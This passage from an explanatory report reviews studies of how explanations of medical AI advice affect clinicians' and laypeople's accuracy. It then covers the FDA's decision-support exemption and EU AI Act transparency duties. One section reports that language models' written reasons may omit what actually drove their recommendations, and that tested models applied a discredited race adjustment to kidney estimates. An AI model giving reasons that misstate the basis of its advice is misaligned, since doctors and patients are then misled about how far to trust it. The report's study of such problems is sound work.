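The heat maps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps might have lowered accuracy slightly or usefully restored up to nearly two-thirds of the loss, but they did not restore all of it. It is also unclear whether adding the maps to the standard model helped, because the gain was only 1.5 points and the two confidence intervals overlap by about two-thirds of their width.

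A written argument gives a doctor more to check than a heat map, which leaves the doctor to guess why an area mattered. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore. In the trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the doctors, three of the AI's suggestions contained planted errors. One of these suggestions gave a diagnosis of ALS, a fatal disease, for a woman with typical signs of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle weakness, and cited a test result that the doctors had never received.

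The doctors given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate an AI's answers. Bihorac points out that nobody can tell how much the course helped, because there was no untrained group.

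### Explanations in plain language

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of different explanations. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first of its two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw twelve photographs with a neural network's predictions, ten of which were correct. The predictions came with one of four kinds of support: a confidence level only, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

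| Support | Change in accuracy when the prediction was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped people when the network was right, the more it hurt them when the network was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people more willing to agree with the network but no better at judging when to. Written explanations still raised accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence level alone, though Xu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the four kinds. The ranking also depends on the network's accuracy. If the figures in the table stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction once that accuracy fell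 below about 58%.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without help, their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. The network's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction seemed to help most and the written explanation least, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy.

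Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this result as clinicians catching the AI's errors. In the article, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the software against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This account is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Doctors who are right one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, so bad advice could mostly replace one wrong answer with another.

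Xu and colleagues compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the network was wrong. But this measure partly reflects skill, because someone who was right only 11.5% of the time would usually count as deferential even if they ignored the network completely.

The comparison of timing doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly decided who would see the network's prediction before making a diagnosis. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. This agrees with the third apartment experiment, where people made their own estimates first and the disadvantage of a clear model disappeared. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

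The written explanations had one benefit: doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), which could help them recognize when to ask a colleague. GPT-4V, an early language model that can process images, wrote the explanations to justify predictions another network had already made. Newer models might write better explanations, but these could also make wrong answers more persuasive.

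### Brain scans, and advice that people wrongly reject

People can err by following bad AI advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting good advice (under-reliance). Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied both errors in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT scans, in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), which summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the advice was correct in 80% of cases.

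Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who would be right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. This improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it doesn't show how much the annotations contributed. Annotated advice didn't save a significant amount of time.

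The finding that under-reliance is worse depends partly on how often the advice was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the good advice and accepts 30% of the bad wrongly rejects four predictions and wrongly accepts three. With a less accurate model, the same reader would make more mistakes by accepting bad advice. The study is good evidence that annotations can persuade people to accept a correct answer, which is valuable, but not that they help people catch a wrong one.

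A smaller study found little benefit from adding explanations to AI predictions. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

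The results may differ partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they were simpler than the task, or if people earned money for correct answers. A radiologist can look at an annotated spot on a CT scan and see whether there is blood, but a coloured patch over a lung gives them nothing so definite to check. The brain scan and respiratory failure studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason, but a researcher could test it by giving the same readers both kinds of explanation for the same scans.

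### What clinicians and patients ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in what to do with a result and how it fitted into their work. They often learned what a system was good for by trying it out, and they largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions. They also reported little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

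This suggests that many clinicians don't see auditing a model as their job, although 16 interviews can't show how common the attitude is. The need for explanations also varies with the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, which drew on interviews with 14 critical care clinicians in Australia, a nurse wanted less explanation for a prediction of when a bed would become free than for a diagnosis that could be confused with another. A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

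A senior doctor in the same study preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Preferring explanations that match existing beliefs could make errors harder to catch, because an explanation will seem especially convincing when the model and the doctor are wrong in the same way.

Patients may want different explanations than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study using clinical scenarios, in which doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, as when a bank tells a rejected applicant what would have got the loan approved.

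Satisfaction and trust are poor measures of whether people catch errors. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly explanations higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the software and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Both results are welcome if the model is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that it tested only correct advice, so its positive result cannot show what happens when the advice is wrong.

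### Checking a whole model and judging one patient

In all these experiments, people judged one case at a time, whereas the doctors in Pittsburgh examined the asthma rule itself. This difference affects what we can learn from the experiments about interpretable models.

A developer checking a model before release looks for bad patterns anywhere in it, and can take days to examine the training data, run further tests and ask specialists. A clinician has to judge whether one prediction is right for one patient, usually while other patients wait. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that oversight requires the clinician to have knowledge, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene, as well as being present. Unlike the developer, the clinician can see things about the patient that are missing from the model.

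The arithmetic is different too. Suppose a fault affects 200 patients a year, and the clinician treating each one has a 30% chance of noticing it. If clinicians who notice simply overrule the prediction, 140 patients are still at risk. Now suppose three developers each have the same 30% chance of finding the fault before release. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is

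$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%$$

and fixing it then protects all 200 patients. In practice, developers with the same training may share blind spots, which would lower this figure. But a modest ability to spot faults is clearly worth more when people use it on the whole model.

Developers may therefore still benefit from a readable model, despite the poor results for clinicians. Most of the clinical experiments also tested post-hoc explanations of black boxes rather than interpretable models. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues came closer to testing an interpretable model. Their network estimates the age of a fetus and, like the seizure network, uses prototypes. They emphasise how much clinicians varied in trust, reliance and performance. The discovery of the asthma rule doesn't show that a busy doctor would catch a similar fault from one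 patient's prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a small version of the developers' advantage when they designed the trap apartments. They read the model's weights and could easily see that it would overprice extra bathrooms. The clear model helped them find this weakness even though it hindered their participants, but they knew they were looking for one. Time to think can also help people explain away an oddity, as most of the data scientists did with the loan model in Wang and colleagues' study.

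A proper test for developers would use the same approach of planting errors, but in the whole model:

1. Take real patient records and plant several known faults, such as making a dangerous illness look protective or entering missing test results as zero. Leave some datasets unaltered, to measure false alarms.
2. Train an interpretable model and a black box of similar accuracy on each dataset.
3. Recruit teams that each include a developer and a doctor, and randomly give them the interpretable model, the black box with post-hoc explanations, or the black box alone.
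4. Give every team the same data and the same few days, and let them run any tests they like.
5. Count the faults they find and the sound patterns they wrongly reject. Then test their repaired models on records without the planted faults.

A good team can learn a lot about a black box by changing one feature at a time and watching the prediction. Without the group that has only a black box, nobody could tell whether the readable model helped or whether any careful team would have found the faults.

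Cost is the main obstacle to these experiments because they need many teams. Suppose teams find a given fault 60% of the time with a readable model and 40% of the time without one. A study with one fault per team would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Planting five faults in each model could reduce this to between 20 and 30 teams per group, depending on how much the teams differ in skill.

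## The US rule that doctors must be able to review the basis of software advice

US law gives developers a reason to show doctors how software reaches its advice, although experiments offer little evidence that seeing this helps clinicians catch more errors. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a professional review the basis of its recommendations. Software that doesn't meet this requirement counts as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective before a company sells it.

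### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not binding, but developers who depart from it risk a dispute with the regulator. Exempt software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
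2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

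The first condition rules out most imaging software in this field. Software can meet this condition if it uses a radiologist's written report of a mammogram, but not if it uses the mammogram itself. The FDA defines a pattern as a series of repeated measurements, so a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern.

Congress put this boundary in the Act, and the FDA notes that it had regulated such products as devices for many years. There is also a practical argument for the boundary, because a doctor can compare a written finding with the rest of the record but can't follow what a program extracted from millions of pixels. However, the condition depends only on the type of input. AsymMirai, the simplified mammography model, would therefore still be a device, like the black-box model it came from, even though it marks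 the area behind its score with a red box.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they need to be
- the logic or method, summarised in plain language
- the data behind it, so that doctors can judge whether their own patients are similar
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the software performs unreliably or nobody has tested it
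- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

This requirement applies even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses the written mammogram report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because doctors can't tell which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed between sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

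### What changed in 2026

The previous guidance dated from 2022. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), its disclosure demands seemed virtually impossible to meet, and developers did not know how to explain a recommendation without revealing proprietary information. The law firm Covington compared it with the version that the FDA issued on 6 January 2026:

| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
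|---|---|---|
| Single recommendations | Exempt software had to offer a list of options | The FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails the third condition | Software fails the fourth condition |
| Disclosure of data, logic and validation | Detailed recommendations | Much the same, but with the most useful information first and further detail available |

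The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be legally a device, but it has promised not to enforce the device rules in some cases. For example, it will not enforce them for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The promise does not cover a program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, or one that also uses genetic data with no established relevance. Covington points out that the agency has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

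The change on time-critical decisions makes little practical difference, but it puts the restriction in a more logical place. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor who has to act within minutes can't study the basis of a recommendation, however clearly the developer presents it. The agency has not defined "time-critical" either.

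Later developments in 2026 have been smaller. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete some leftover references to time-critical decisions. In April a House discussion draft of the *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026* (2026) proposed writing the exception for single recommendations into law, so that the agency could not simply withdraw it. In response, the patient-safety organisation ECRI urged Congress to strengthen oversight and transparency requirements.

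In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather comments. It does not set policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper does not settle which generative AI products are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes, so developers still have to work that out from the four conditions.

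### A score that doctors can add up

The seizure score 2HELPS2B is about as easy to review as a model can be. A doctor who uses it on paper isn't using software, so the law matters only if someone turns the score into software. For example, a hospital might buy a program that shows the points, the seizure risk and the recommended hours of monitoring after a specialist ticks the findings from an EEG.

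The program would probably meet the first two conditions, because the specialist has already turned the EEG into written findings. The FDA treats a professional's notes on a heart tracing as medical information, and notes on an EEG are similar. If a neural network analyzed the EEG and entered the findings instead, the product would be a device.

The third condition is harder to meet because the program gives one risk and one duration instead of a list of options, so it would need the new leniency for single recommendations. The fourth condition should be easy to meet because the doctor can see the whole calculation and correct any item in it. The developer would also have to describe the evidence, including, for example, that the validation study included only patients whose doctors had ordered long monitoring.

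Timing is the main uncertainty. The score predicts seizures over the next 72 hours, and the FDA's heart disease example excludes predictions for the next 24 hours. Deciding when to stop monitoring is rarely an emergency, so the program has a good case for exemption, but a cautious developer might ask the FDA first.

Even a very simple score can be a device when the decision is urgent. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke, to help a doctor decide whether to start a drug. The agency regulates it because the doctor has to decide quickly. The FDA also regulates programs that warn of sepsis, so the sepsis model whose curves a doctor edited by hand would be a device if a hospital used it for alerts.

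### A language model that cites its sources

Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to treat a patient's depression. The model reads the diagnosis, age and current medicines in the patient's record, recommends one antidepressant, writes a paragraph of reasons and cites three clinical trials.

The model meets the first condition because it uses only text, and the second condition allows information from trials and medical records. It would probably fail the third, because several antidepressants are usually suitable and the FDA is lenient only when just one option is appropriate. The developer could fix this by having the model rank several drugs.

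The closest guide to the fourth condition is a pair of examples in which software ranks drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The FDA would exempt the software for cancer drugs, which shows doctors how the developer selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises how strong each study is, and shows which studies best match the patient. It would regulate the software for depression because that software does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

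A language model could display all the same items, but Covington observes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products can meet the conditions. The agency mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might summarise. So whether a language model meets them depends on what counts as the basis of its advice.

### Computation, reasons, evidence or track record

If "the basis" means the model's computation, no current language model can qualify, because nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind an answer. The FDA does not seem to require doctors to follow them, since it asks for only a summary of the general approach. But it also wants doctors to understand how the logic applied to the patient, and it faulted the mammogram program for not showing which variables mattered most. The seizure score easily meets those requirements. The developer of a language model can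 describe its training in general terms but can't say with confidence why it chose one drug over another.

The written reasons look like an answer to that, but the model generates them as text, and they may leave out whatever influenced the recommendation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, developed a way to measure such influences from the outside. It works like this:

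1. Choose the features that might affect the answer, such as age, sex and race.
2. Generate thousands of imaginary patients with random values for those features.
3. Describe each patient to the language model and ask for a number.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts the model's answers from the features.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how well 20,000 imaginary patients' kidneys filtered blood. An equation from 2009 raised this estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, but medical societies have since rejected the adjustment. The language models still applied it to varying degrees. On average, GPT-4 gave estimates 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same age, sex and blood creatinine. The difference was 22.7% for Claude and only 0.8% for Gemini.

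If GPT-4 estimated a white patient's filtration rate at 55, it would typically estimate an otherwise identical Black patient's at about 55 × 1.153 = 63. Doctors generally treat a rate that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so they could miss the disease in the Black patient.

The same research covered the ten-year risk of heart disease, using 20 features. Higher uric acid raised the risk estimates of GPT-4 and Claude but lowered Gemini's. The weight on waist-to-hip ratio was nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4. These models could easily give a doctor similar-sounding reasons while weighting the facts quite differently. They also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers repeated a question about the same patient.

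Fitting an equation to a black box has the weaknesses of any post-hoc explanation, and the equation describes the black box's average behaviour rather than any individual answer. But the result on race is more convincing than ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, because Han and colleagues assigned race at random, so differences in the other features can't explain the gap.

The experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may have dropped the adjustment. They also measured only the numbers, so they don't show whether the models would have mentioned race if asked for their reasons. A direct test would change only the patient's race, record whether the recommended treatment changes, and, when it does, count how often the written reasons mention race. Until someone runs this test on a product, its written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its advice.

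The cited evidence is more useful because a doctor can check it without knowing how the model works. If three good trials show that a drug helps patients like this one, they support the recommendation even if the model chose the drug for a bad reason.

Real citations can still mislead if the model leaves out trials with conflicting results. The FDA's cancer example deals with this by disclosing how the studies were selected. A language model that picks studies from memory can't reliably report how it chose them. A developer could instead use an ordinary search program with fixed, published criteria, then have the model summarise every study the search returns. A doctor would still need to open the studies, and might not have time for more than one.

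Doctors can't check a bare risk estimate against trial results. Trials can show that an antidepressant works, but they can't confirm that a particular patient has a 12% chance of a seizure. A doctor has to check the calculation itself or rely on how accurate the model has been for similar patients.

Doctors can learn from the model's validation results how often to expect mistakes, but not whether a particular recommendation is one of them. The validation results are also the best place to report hidden influences such as race, because Han and colleagues needed thousands of answers to find the adjustment, and a doctor looking at one patient would never see it. The FDA asks for validation results as part of the basis, but if they were enough alone, an opaque model with good statistics would qualify and the fourth condition would mean very little.

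The most sensible reading is that the basis of a treatment recommendation is the evidence for it and how that evidence applies to the patient, with validation results to show how far to trust the software's selection. A language model could then qualify if it gave doctors complete evidence that they could check. The model's explanation of its reasoning would help doctors navigate the evidence but would not count as part of it.

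### What the exemption rewards

A developer whose software qualifies avoids the cost and delay of device regulation. This gives developers an incentive to use readable models for tasks based on medical records, and the exemption poses little risk to patients when doctors can check the advice properly. But exempt software also goes without an outside check. The 1990s pneumonia regression might have qualified if its developers had left in its negative weight on asthma and disclosed it, and if the FDA had not considered the decision time-critical. Each doctor would then have had to notice the problem.

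The fourth condition also concerns what developers intend rather than what doctors do. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests. These tests would be much more informative if developers planted errors in the recommendations and counted how many the doctors caught. Otherwise, a company could get the exemption by adding citations and fluent explanations to an opaque model, without making its errors easier to find. This is far easier than building an interpretable model.

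Some companies already design their products to stay outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". These tools handle administrative work, for example, or follow up on established guidelines.

Developers of opaque software can instead accept device regulation and show that the product works. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Evidence such as the Swedish mammography trial can support a product whose reasoning nobody can follow. This route also suits companies that don't want to publish their methods, because they can show confidential information to the regulator instead of to every doctor.

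The August discussion paper suggests that the agency would take a similar approach to generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. Developers would then confirm that it works in practice, for example by running it on real patients without showing doctors the results, or by having clinicians judge its answers. Neither step requires anyone to understand the model's computation.

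The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make the device route cheaper and weaken developers' incentive to make their software reviewable. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past, although its earlier guidance allowed it.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI product as a medical device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that UpDoc announced FDA approval for medication management software with a patient-facing language model. The two statements may differ over what counts as generative AI, or over which part of UpDoc's product the agency reviewed.

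### Transparency duties in the European Union

In the United States, software can avoid device regulation partly by making the basis of its advice reviewable. The EU's AI Act instead adds a transparency requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need an independent safety assessment under EU device law.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks, much like the FDA's list. They must also include information that helps explain the output, but only where applicable, so the Act does not ban black boxes. After a postponement in 2026, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and from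 2 August 2028 to medical devices.

Article 86 lets someone who is significantly harmed by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the listed uses but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient could therefore ask why emergency triage software gave them a low priority, but could not use Article 86 to ask about a mammography score. The article's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the provision that classifies the listed uses as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so patients probably can't rely on the right before then.
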